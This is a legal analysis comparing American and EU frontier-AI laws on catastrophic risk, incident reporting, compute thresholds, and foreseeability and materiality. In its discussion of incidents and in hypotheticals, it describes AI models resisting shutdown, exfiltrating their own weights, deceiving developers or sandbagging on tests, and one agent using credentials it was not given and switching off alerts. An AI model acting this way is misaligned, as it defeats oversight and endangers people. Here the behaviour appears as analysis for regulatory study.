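New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, defined a safety incident as an event that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. The National Law Review lists the escape of model weights, the critical failure of technical controls and unauthorized use among such events. The amendment that replaced this text with California's definition became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

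American aviation rules require an aircraft's operator to report a flight control failure or a fire in flight even if nobody is hurt, because the next failure may kill people. The federal bill likewise covers incidents with frontier models that harm nobody, but it is less precise. It doesn't define "loss of control", so an agent that ran for ten seconds after a stop command might be reportable. An employee opening a file of weights without permission certainly would be. An agency that received thousands of such reports could easily miss the one about a model copying itself abroad. A better definition would name specific events, such as weights leaving the developer's machines or a stop command failing for longer than a set time.

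The EU Code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if no one is injured, and it includes "(self-)exfiltration", which covers a model removing its own weights. But its list of reportable events has no separate entry for loss of control. If a model resisted shutdown for a day without hurting anyone or exfiltrating itself, that would be at most a "near miss", the Code's term for when a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The signatory would not have to file an incident report, though it might have to update the safety report on the model that it gives the AI Office.

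The whistleblower chapter of SB 53 protects employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. For incidents involving model weights, its definition includes property loss as a qualifying harm, unlike the definition used for reporting, with no explanation in the act. Intangible property counts and weights are valuable secrets, so a theft of weights is arguably a loss of property in itself. An engineer whose whole job is to prevent such thefts therefore has a stronger claim to protection than she would under the reporting definition.

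Deception is the only event that a developer may have to report under the state laws before anyone is hurt, so the wording of the clause matters. The exception for tests is sensible in principle, because developers deliberately build situations that tempt a model to deceive them, and reporting every instance would overwhelm the regulator. The exception covers only a test "designed to elicit this behavior", so deception that turns up during an unrelated test, such as one of coding ability, should still count. But most evidence of deception comes from tests, and a developer could avoid reporting it by describing a broad test as one designed to elicit every sort of misbehavior. The clause also doesn't apply if the model misleads only a customer and not its developer.

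The EU Code defines deception by its effect, as behavior that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others. One example is a model detecting that it is being tested and deliberately underperforming. This definition avoids arguments about whether the model meant to mislead, and it protects customers as well as developers. But it may be too broad, because a model that consistently gets a historical date wrong also systematically produces false beliefs, which nobody would ordinarily call deception.

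### Mapping pathways to harm

Chin's paper is an attempt to make discussion of these risks more concrete. It describes six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions, then traces one scenario for each from a hazard (a source of potential harm, usually a capability) through an event to a consequence. Besides intent and competency, the dimensions are:

- entity: whether the risk comes from humans, from AI or from both
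- polarity: whether one agent is responsible or several
- linearity: whether the harm follows a direct chain of causes or emerges from feedback and interaction
- reach: whether the harm stays mainly with those involved or spreads to outsiders
- order: whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of other effects

Chin describes a sudden and a gradual form of loss of control. In the sudden form, one highly capable system carries out plans that end in catastrophe. Chin classes its intent as "variable" and requires only that the system be competent enough to make and execute the plans. A drafter who followed this approach could drop the comparison with crimes and the question of malice. The gradual form resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, in that many systems take over economic activity until people can no longer support themselves or make their own choices. No single model evades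 control in this form, so the clause on evading control does not cover it.

Chin compares the gradual form to the Flash Crash of May 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one large sale helped wipe almost $1 trillion off the value of American shares. Most of that value recovered within half an hour. A similar crash caused by frontier models would probably not count as catastrophic under SB 53, because each model might be doing exactly what its owner wanted, and the act excludes lost share value anyway.

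The sequence of hazard, event and consequence is more useful to drafters than the dimensions are, because it shows at what point a duty begins. Suppose a water company uses an agent to maintain its software:

1. The agent lacks permission to install an update.
2. It uses an administrator's credentials, which nobody gave it.
3. It switches off an alert that would have told the company's staff.
4. The update disables the purification controls at a treatment plant.
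5. Seventy people become seriously ill.

Under the federal bill, the developer might have to report a loss of control at step 2, if it knew about it. The state laws require nothing until people fall ill at step 5. The deception clause doesn't apply at step 3, because the agent deceived the water company rather than its own developer. California's reporting duty therefore starts later than the federal one, when a loss of control causes harm rather than when it happens.

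The dimensions are too loose for a statute. Several values are just "variable", and the paper assigns them inconsistently. Its discussion of gradual loss of control lists competency and order as variable, but the summary table lists them as "competent" and "first-order". Two regulators applying the scheme separately would disagree at least as often. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective, that each risk has only one scenario and that the paper estimates neither probability nor severity. The scenario for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction. Chin also uses "catastrophic" for harms on the scale of several million deaths, so the scenarios would have to be scaled down to illustrate a law that applies from 51 injuries.

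Pathways are better suited to a developer's framework than to a legal definition, because developers can revise them as models change. The EU Code already requires them, since signatories must write scenarios for every systemic risk they identify and model how each could come about. The Code calls this "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity, and Chin adds that "threat" implies an attacker, which an accident may not have. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to write down how an accident would unfold.

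## Which models, developers and uses are covered

A law's definition of risk affects only the developers the law covers. Suppose a university releases a small protein-design model, and someone uses it to make a toxin that kills 500 people. That is about ten times the casualty threshold in SB 53, but the act would have required nothing of the university because the model wasn't a frontier model. All the laws have filters like this. Most filters depend on how much computing went into a model or how much money its developer has, and a few depend on how people use the model.

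### Training compute

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) of training data. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need about 10^26 operations, which is the American threshold. The EU threshold is 10^25, a tenth of that.

The two figures also have different legal effects. The American texts define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of its capabilities. In the EU, passing 10^25 only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the figure.

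SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the federal bill count later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) toward a model's total training compute, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. But two companies that split the training between them might each stay under it. In the statutory text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. If one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25 more, the total passes 10^26, but neither company seems to be a frontier developer. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act's definitions, has the same wording.

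SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered more of the companies that build on others' models. A company became a developer if it fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. New York's amended act doesn't cover companies that only host others' models or build applications on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

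A compute threshold also misses distillation, in which a developer cheaply transfers much of a large model's ability to a smaller one by training it on the large model's outputs. New York's original text covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of about $5 million or more, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Neither the amended definitions nor SB 53 has such a rule. A company could spend $20 million on a distilled model that kept most of the original's knowledge of pathogens, and it would not count as a frontier model under either law.

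Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, add that advances in reinforcement learning and compute efficiency have already undermined the EU threshold. As training becomes more efficient, developers need less compute to reach a given capability, so the number of dangerous models below a fixed threshold grows each year. The federal bill would make this worse, because the official who reviews its thresholds could only raise them.

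Compute still has practical advantages over the alternatives because developers can estimate it in advance and outsiders can check their figures against chip purchases and cloud bills. California's legislators acknowledged its weakness in a finding of SB 53, where they wrote that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may require further legislation, though the act does not currently cover them.

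### Revenue and spending

Most of the American texts add a financial test, so that the heaviest duties apply only to companies that can afford them.

| Text | Models covered | Developers with the fullest duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10^25 operations | No revenue or spending test |
| SB 1047 | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, plus some fine-tuned models | All developers of covered models |
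| RAISE Act as first passed | Above 10^26 operations, plus some distilled models | Over $100 million in total compute cost for frontier models |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act as amended | Above 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act bill, large developers | Above 10^26 operations | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
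| FRONTIER Act bill, very large developers | Above 10^26 operations | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |

The U.S. House of Representatives bill requires large developers to publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit. Very large developers must also retain a licensed outside assessor. Frontier developers below both tiers must still report incidents and publish basic information about their models, as they do in California.

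A revenue test can miss a well-funded laboratory that doesn't sell anything yet. A new company that raised $5 billion from investors and spent it on training would not be a large developer under SB 53, because it would have no revenue, or under the federal bill, because a developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test. New York's original law would have covered it, because its test counted only compute costs. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment replaced this test with California's $500 million in revenue. Spending is a better guide than revenue to what a laboratory can build. Congress could cover such companies by requiring either test instead of both. This would add few companies, because each would still have to train a frontier model.

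Conversely, a company with $600 million in revenue last year and $800 million in AI spending over three years would be a large developer in California but not under the federal bill. If Congress passed the July text and it displaced SB 53's requirements, that company might no longer have to publish a framework.

Both SB 53 and the federal bill count the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a wealthy parent company can't avoid the law by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary. SB 53 covers both direct and indirect control. The federal definition refers only to control "through an intermediary", so read literally it excludes the simplest corporate structure, in which a parent owns its laboratory directly. This is almost certainly a drafting mistake.

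### How the EU classifies a model

The EU AI Act places systemic-risk duties only on providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 3(63), such a model must display "significant generality", be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for many downstream applications. Article 51 classifies it as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also classify a model this way if it decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, based on criteria in Annex XIII that include its size, its types of input and output, and its number of users.

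Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, high-impact capabilities seem to be enough for a model to be classified as having systemic risk, but arguably the model must also pose an actual systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines the risk separately from the capabilities. Article 52 lets a provider argue that its model has high-impact capabilities but, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. That provision would be pointless if capabilities alone were enough.

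The argument is sound, but it is of limited help to providers. They have to make the case themselves, the Commission can reject it, and the word "exceptionally" suggests that few should succeed. For example, a provider that limited a very capable model to ten vetted hospitals would have trouble, because restricted access is arguably part of how it sells the model and not a characteristic of the model itself.

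Requiring both elements also narrows the law, since a less advanced model can't qualify however much damage it might do. Hacker and colleagues object that this contradicts decades of work on systemic risk in finance, which focuses on how institutions interact rather than on the properties of any one of them. If forty banks used small models trained on similar data, the models might all sell the same assets on the same afternoon, even if none had been trained with anywhere near 10^25 operations. The objection is a convincing criticism of the term "systemic risk", but it is harder to use for choosing which developers to regulate, because the provider of one small model can't know what the other thirty-nine will do.

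### A biological model outside the definition

ESM3 is a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that ESM3's providers should have to assess and reduce the risk that someone uses it to develop a biological weapon. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, building, learning from tests and weaponization. The smallest version is free to download, and the two larger ones are available only through an online service with safety filters.

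Their judgments about the seven steps are subjective, as they acknowledge, and rely on the model's documentation rather than experiments. They also cite other researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much to the real danger. But even if their risk assessment were right, the legal problem would remain, because ESM3 probably isn't a general-purpose model.

The text of the Act leaves some doubt about whether ESM3 counts as a general model. Recital 98 suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision, should count, and ESM3's smallest version has 1.4 billion. Recital 99, however, gives models that handle text, audio, images or video as examples. The Commission's guidelines go further and set an indicative test of more than 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates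 proteins, and the guidelines list models of physical systems among those outside the definition.

Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output that the Commission can consider when it decides whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. But the Commission can't make that decision about a model that handles only biological sequences, because such a model doesn't count as general-purpose.

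Qureshi and colleagues probably overstate the compute used to train the smallest version. They give 1.07 × 10^24 operations and conclude that it exceeds the guidelines' threshold of 10^23 tenfold. By the rule of thumb, training 1.4 billion parameters on 771 billion tokens takes about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, so the developer would have had to run through the data some 165 times to reach their figure. That figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the smallest version, which is the downloadable one, falls well below the threshold.

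They propose three remedies. The first is for the Commission to drop the language requirement from its guidelines, but the freely available version of ESM3 would still fail the compute test. The second is to read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 under Article 51. The Commission would then have to accept that designing proteins, predicting their structure and describing their function are distinct enough tasks to make the model general-purpose, and a court might disagree. The third is an amendment that lets the Commission designate a model under Annex XIII whether or not it is general-purpose. This would take longest but fits the problem best.

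American law wouldn't cover ESM3 either. Even its largest version used about a hundredth of the compute needed to meet SB 53's threshold, and the act applies only to foundation models, which must be designed for "generality of output". SB 1047 had no generality requirement, so it could have covered a much larger biological model that SB 53 arguably would not cover.

### Newsom's veto and the dispute over context

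Governor Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it regulated models by size. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operates in high-risk environments, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He still agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

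Supporters of SB 1047 replied that a general model's dangerous capability exists before anyone chooses how to use the model. Wiener, the bill's author, told KQED that the question was whether to let large models make it easier to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon. The AI blogger thezvi argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that if developers are allowed to build such systems unsafely, restricting how the systems are used comes too late, because nobody can enforce the restrictions on the users or the systems.

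ESM3 is evidence for Newsom's point about small models, because it is specialized and far below SB 1047's threshold but may still help someone develop a biological weapon. That is a reason to cover more models, but Newsom also objected to regulating basic functions, which is a reason to cover fewer uses. He doesn't explain in his message how a single law could do both.

The complaint about basic functions is weaker. A recipe assistant and a chemistry assistant may run on the same model, and anyone who gets past the recipe assistant's safeguards has access to the same knowledge of chemistry. SB 1047 would have required the developer to assess the model rather than each use of it. A rule for high-risk environments, such as hospitals and power stations, would also do little against misuse, because a terrorist could ask a chatbot about nerve agents at home.

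Newsom's case is stronger for accidents. A model that ignores a stop command can do far more harm controlling a chemical plant than drafting letters. The reply also overstates how hard it is to limit use. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor requests, close accounts and withhold tools. It loses nearly all of that control once it publishes the weights, so the reply is strongest for models that anyone can download.

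A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold and no test for high-risk environments. Its duties are much lighter, which may explain his change of mind better than any change in coverage. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what the sponsors dropped, including the shutdown capability, the requirements that applied before training and the annual audits.

### Internal use

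SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so the risk can exist before any customer has access. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The federal bill would impose a similar duty, but the Commerce Department would have to agree to a different schedule. SB 1047 also covered internal use, except use solely for training, evaluation or compliance with the law.

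The public learns much less about models used only internally, because SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model to others. A company could use its best model for a year to write its own software without publishing a report. The company's framework must describe how the company reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", but the act doesn't define "extensively". Twenty engineers running thousands of agents around the clock ought to count as extensive use, but a developer that measured use by the number of employees could disagree.

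### Changes to a model and combinations with other software

A model can become more dangerous after release without further training, for example if a developer lets an existing chatbot browse the internet and run code. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, such as an interface. On these definitions, the developer has changed the system but not the model, so a law that covered only changes to the model would not apply.

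The federal bill avoids this problem by defining a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature, letting users fine-tune the model or releasing its weights. The developer must then publish a new transparency report, including the results of its risk assessments. SB 53 also requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide when a change is big enough to require one.

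The federal definition has two weaknesses. A change counts only if it "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk, so a developer may have to assess the risk to find out whether an assessment is required, unless the Commerce Department's regulations clarify this. The definition also focuses so heavily on deployment that it might not cover retraining. If a developer improved a model's hacking skills through further training and offered it to the same customers in the same way, the developer could argue that the deployment had not changed. Regulators would then have to treat the retrained model as a new one.

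Customers also combine models with their own software. The American texts exclude harm from such a combination if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm, which implies that the harm can count if the model did. If a customer connects a frontier model to a drone's control software, the developer can rely on the exclusion when the model only writes the maintenance log, but not when the model picks the targets, even though somebody else wrote the rest of the program.

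Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, an application built on another developer's model, of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible instead of the model's developer because components they had added elicited the content. SB 53 has no equivalent way to shift duties to a company that builds on a model, so a company that gave a frontier model dangerous tools would have no duties under the act unless it was itself a frontier developer.

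### Lawful federal activity

SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the federal bill all exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". SB 1047 was stricter, making an exception only where its requirements would strictly conflict with a federal contract, and it still applied to every other use of the same model. The states have a constitutional reason for caution because they generally can't regulate the federal government's own operations. Congress can regulate those operations, so the exclusion in the federal bill is a policy choice.

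The exclusion could remove some of the most serious risks from the definition, such as those from a model that helps run nuclear command systems or military cyber operations. The EU AI Act similarly excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

It is unclear how far the American exclusion extends to contractors. Suppose a company trains a hacking model for an intelligence agency and keeps a copy on its own servers. The agency's lawful operations are excluded, but storing the copy is the company's activity, so the risk that someone steals it and uses it to attack a hospital should still count. A model the government trained itself would be further outside the law. New York defines a "person" to include only individuals and nongovernmental organizations, so a federal laboratory could not be a frontier developer there no matter how much compute it used.

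## How likely the harm must be and how closely the model must cause it

A definition of catastrophic risk also has to separate serious possibilities from remote ones, because a developer can't prepare for every disaster it can imagine. California's SB 53 defines the term as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's activity "will materially contribute" to the casualties or damage. The amended RAISE Act and the U.S. House of Representatives bill use the same formula, while the EU and the original RAISE Act use different ones.

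| Text | How likely the harm must be | Causal link | Extra conditions if another person inflicts the harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, RAISE Act as amended, FRONTIER Act bill | "Foreseeable and material risk" | The developer's activity "will materially contribute" | None |
| RAISE Act as first passed | "Unreasonable risk", in a separate ban on deployment | The developer's activity "caused or materially enabled" the harm | Substantial factor, probable consequence, reasonably preventable |
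| EU AI Act | "Actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, unless the model's reach is enough | Risk "specific to" high-impact capabilities | None |

A law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, quotes New York's amended definition as also requiring that a model evade control "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". That would make the definition circular, because it would use the term it defines. The same phrase appears in California's clause on deceptive models, so the law firm may have put it in the wrong place.

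### Foreseeable, material, will and could

"Foreseeable" excludes very little on its own, since novelists have written about machines that kill people for a century. The EU Act uses "reasonably foreseeable", but SB 53 omits "reasonably". A court would probably read that word into SB 53, because otherwise the statute's other qualifier, "material", would have to exclude nearly every far-fetched scenario by itself.

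Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill defines "material". It could mean that the harm is fairly probable, or that a court would consider the risk important given both the probability and the size of the harm. The choice between these readings matters much more for extinction than for a common danger.

"Will" is less strict than it looks, because a risk that harm will occur is only a chance of harm. The Future of Privacy Forum reasonably paraphrases the word as "could", but its summary also drops "materially" and lists the three causes as alternatives to the casualty figure. Under that summary, a model that briefly evaded control in an empty laboratory would pose a catastrophic risk, whereas the statute requires a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

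SB 53 does use "could" elsewhere, in requiring a large developer to describe how it assesses whether a model has capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is already a chance of harm, so this provision covers capabilities that only might create such a chance. Lack of proof that a danger is material is therefore a poor excuse for leaving it out of the assessments.

### Partial help with a weapon

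Suppose a man with some laboratory training learns from a frontier model why his bacterial cultures keep dying. He then gets advice from a small free model on spreading the bacteria, buys a garden sprayer and kills 80 people.

Under SB 53, a regulator would have to show that the frontier model's help was expert-level, that the risk of such an attack was foreseeable and material beforehand, and that the developer's activity would materially contribute to the deaths. The act doesn't define "materially contribute". Civil courts in California generally ask whether conduct was a "substantial factor" in a harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one, and a harm can have several such factors. If a court read SB 53 the same way, rescuing the cultures would probably be enough, even though the second model and the sprayer also contributed.

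SB 53 has a separate exclusion for combinations with other software, but it applies only if the model made no material contribution, so it adds almost nothing to this test. The same analysis applies to the federal bill, except that the bill uses a different test for the assistance itself.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed made the regulator's task harder by setting three conditions for attributing harm by an "intervening human actor" to a developer's activities. Under the New York State Senate text, the activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the actor's conduct had to be "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of them. Gluck gives the third condition, that someone could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm.

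Both Gluck's commentary and the Future of Privacy Forum's summary reverse that third condition, describing it as a requirement that the harm could not reasonably have been prevented. Under that reading, developers would have been responsible only for harm they were unable to prevent. Both also present the conditions as applying to every harm, when they applied only to harm that another person inflicted.

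"Probable consequence" is the most difficult of New York's conditions. If it means more likely than not, the result depends on whether the court considers one particular user or all users together. Suppose a model has 100 million users, each with a one in 50 million chance of attempting an attack. Any particular user is extremely unlikely to attempt one, but the chance that at least one user will is about 86 percent. Lawyers also use "probable consequence" more loosely, to mean a result that a sensible person would think might follow. A developer would argue that the phrase means more likely than not and that the court should consider only the particular user.

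As introduced, the New York State Senate bill had a simpler test. It held a developer responsible if the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the attacker to inflict the harm, which is almost exactly what a human uplift study measures. The change to "substantial factor" shifted the focus from how much the model helps people in general to what it did for one attacker.

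A study can still provide some evidence about one attacker. In the earlier example, 24 of 100 people succeeded with the model and 10 of 100 without it. If the model never causes people to fail who would have succeeded without it, it made the difference for about 14 of the 24, or 58 percent. A court that requires proof on the balance of probabilities could conclude that an attacker who succeeded with the model probably needed it. But if 44 people had succeeded with it and 30 without, the uplift would still be 14 points, and the model would have made the difference for only 32 percent of the 44.

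SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because it concerns the risk before an attack. A regulator could rely on how much the model would help all likely attackers as a group, and wouldn't have to prove what this man could have done alone. The EU's AI Office wouldn't have to prove that either, because it could point to the model's ability to lower the barriers to making a biological weapon, which the Code of Practice already treats as a systemic risk. The free model would matter mainly as evidence that the ability was no longer specific to the most advanced models.

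### An accident without precedent

Suppose an electricity company uses a frontier model to schedule repairs. Staff shut the model down, but it has already copied itself to a backup server to finish its work. The copy's commands conflict with the staff's and black out a city during a heat wave, and 90 people die. No model has killed anyone in this way.

Whether the accident was foreseeable depends on how much detail the regulator must prove the developer could have predicted. Nobody could have predicted this server and this heat wave, but many people had predicted that a model might evade shutdown and cause deaths. Courts usually prefer the broader description. In a 1983 case about a car that hit a man in a telephone booth, the Supreme Court of California held that the general character of an event must be foreseeable, but not its exact manner.

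SB 53 itself makes the blackout easier to foresee. Its definition lists evasion of control as a cause, and its findings mention "loss of control", so a developer could hardly claim that nobody had thought of the general danger. The list of causes is closed, so every harm the definition covers must come from a danger the statute already names. Foreseeability will therefore rarely be the main dispute, and developers will have more success arguing that the risk wasn't material.

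That argument could even affect reporting after people have died. One kind of reportable incident under SB 53 is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". If the risk was not foreseeable and material beforehand, a developer could argue that no catastrophic risk existed to materialize. The blackout would still be reportable as a loss of control causing death. The bacterial attack fits no other reportable category, so the developer might argue that it didn't have to report the attack, despite the 80 deaths.

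The conditions for human attackers in New York's first text would not have applied to the blackout. But that text had no clause on evading control, so a regulator would have had to show that the model acted with "no meaningful human intervention" and that its conduct would have been a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human had done the same. In the EU, the deaths would be an "actual" effect, so nobody would have to prove they were foreseeable. The Code would already have required a signatory to assess the risk of losing control before the accident.

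### Why the worst harms may not count as material

The most extreme harms are improbable, and nobody can estimate their probability from how often they have happened. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, give the example of a person using an AI system to create a bioweapon. They explain that a frequentist, who bases probability on observed frequency, may assign zero probability to an event that has never occurred. A Bayesian starts from a prior estimate and gets a probability above zero, but the result depends heavily on that estimate.

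A few years without a disaster are weak evidence about how likely one is. If the annual probability of an attack of this kind were one in 10,000, four years would almost always pass without one, but even if it were 50 percent, four years would pass without one 1 time in 16. The evidence is weaker still because each year's models are more capable than the last.

Whether a risk counts as material can also depend on which event is assessed. If each conversation with a model has a one in 100 billion chance of leading to a catastrophe, no single conversation poses a risk that anyone would call material. But if people have a billion conversations with the model in a year, the annual risk is about 1 percent. Gasiola and colleagues warn that companies could exploit such choices, a practice they call "risk hacking". A company that takes the frequentist view also has an incentive to collect less data,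 because a harm it never observes is assigned a probability of zero.

If "material" requires evidence of a fairly high probability, SB 53 covers smaller catastrophes better than larger ones. A regulator could cite the Tokyo subway attack to show that people attempt mass poisonings, but would have no comparable precedent for a model taking control of a country's infrastructure or for human extinction. A developer could therefore agree that these outcomes would be far worse and still deny that the risk was material.

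### Taking severity into account

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a securities case, the US Supreme Court held that whether a possible merger is material to investors depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Under that approach, a risk of extinction could be material at a much lower probability than a risk of 51 injuries. A finding in SB 53 supports this reading because it calls for due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", and the New York State Legislature kept the same words when it amended the RAISE Act. Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act is more explicit, defining risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm.

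Multiplying probability by severity can make almost any story about extinction material. Suppose a court decides that a one in 1,000 chance of 51 deaths is just enough to be material. The expected toll is 0.051 deaths. With eight billion people alive, a chance of extinction of about one in 157 billion, which nobody can distinguish from zero, gives the same expected toll.

Multiplying probability by severity can also understate a risk. Gasiola and colleagues describe a "blind spot" in which an extreme but improbable harm is rated as a minimal risk. This happens easily when a company scores probability and severity from one to five, because the worst possible harm at the lowest probability scores 5, while a moderate harm at a moderate probability scores 9.

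Gasiola and colleagues think the AI Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which regulators consider how bad a harm would be before they consider how likely it is. They point out that the Act bans some uses, such as most real-time biometric identification by police in public places, without any test of probability. They would also have regulators weigh benefits, which American drafters leave to the standard of care.

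The paper's example gives only limited support for applying the approach to catastrophes. Police who scan every face in a square are certain to interfere with people's privacy, so legislators did not need to ask how probable the harm was. The paper also deals mainly with the Act's risk levels for AI systems, not systemic risk from general-purpose models. Still, starting with severity is a sensible way to read "material" if a court also requires some minimum of evidence.

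### The precautionary and anti-catastrophe principles

The precautionary principle could supply that minimum. Under its best-known version, Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments must not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The principle sets no minimum probability, but it still requires some evidence. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea required precaution where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". A laboratory test in which a model copied itself to avoid shutdown would be such an indication.

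The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle is paralyzing, because regulation and inaction both carry risks. A rule that delayed a dangerous model might also delay a vaccine. He accepted a narrower "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. In those cases he favored a large margin of safety, achieved by the least costly means.

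In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply Sunstein's principle to AI. They argue that regulation is justified without conclusive evidence because the worst outcome would be catastrophic and scientists don't agree on its probability. They are replying to critics such as the law professor John McGinnis, who would postpone regulation of existential risk until regulators know more. Druzin and colleagues think humanity may get only one chance to keep control of a very powerful system, whereas waiting makes sense for a danger that people can correct later.

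Sunstein's principle is a good reason not to treat an unknown probability as zero. It is less useful for drafting, because it applies only while nobody can assign a probability. Many AI researchers estimate the chance of extinction, and a regulator would have to decide whether those guesses count as probabilities. The principle also does not specify which precautions are sufficient. It would justify a rule on safety tests more easily than a ban, since tests cost less.

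### The claimed international duty to regulate

Druzin and colleagues go further than Sunstein and argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction. Their argument has three main steps:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law. It began with the environment but has spread to public health, for example through the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and decisions of EU courts.
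2. The principle can require action as well as permit it. The 2011 law of the sea opinion treated precaution as part of a state's duty of due diligence.
3. The right to life gives this duty a basis in human rights law. States must protect people from threats to life as well as refrain from killing them, and this includes threats from private companies.

For the third step, Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2019 comment by the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Under the comment, states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and a state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has likewise required governments to license and supervise dangerous activities. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must assess the threat from AI and create a legal framework to deter it. Human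 rights law imposes no such duty directly on AI companies.

The first step is the most doubtful, and Druzin and colleagues cite much of the authority against it in their paper's footnotes. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a general principle of international law. One scholar cited in the paper limits it to the environment. The International Court of Justice held in 2010 that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty before it. Druzin and colleagues still call it "logical" to make AI developers prove that their products are safe, though they concede that such a reversal lacks sufficient international support.

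The human rights cases they cite also support their argument less than they suggest. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the Human Rights Committee considered a threat from rising seas 10 to 15 years away but found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. In the European cases, the danger was usually well understood. Experts had warned of a methane explosion at a Turkish rubbish dump, for instance, before one killed people there in 1993, and Turkey was held responsible for the deaths. A court could accept all these decisions and still find the risk of human extinction from AI too speculative.

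Basing the duty on "reasonably foreseeable threats" also brings back the problem that precaution was supposed to solve, because a government that doubts the danger can deny that it is reasonably foreseeable, just as a developer can deny that a risk is material under SB 53. Druzin and colleagues cite surveys showing that many AI researchers take the danger seriously. These surveys are evidence that people foresee the danger, but not evidence of how probable it is.

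Even if the duty exists, the United States and China, the countries that matter most, could largely ignore it. The United States has ratified the covenant but declared that its courts can't apply it directly, and it doesn't accept individual complaints to the Human Rights Committee. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it. Druzin and colleagues also leave open what form regulation should take, so a government could claim that a law like SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish and report, already satisfies the duty.

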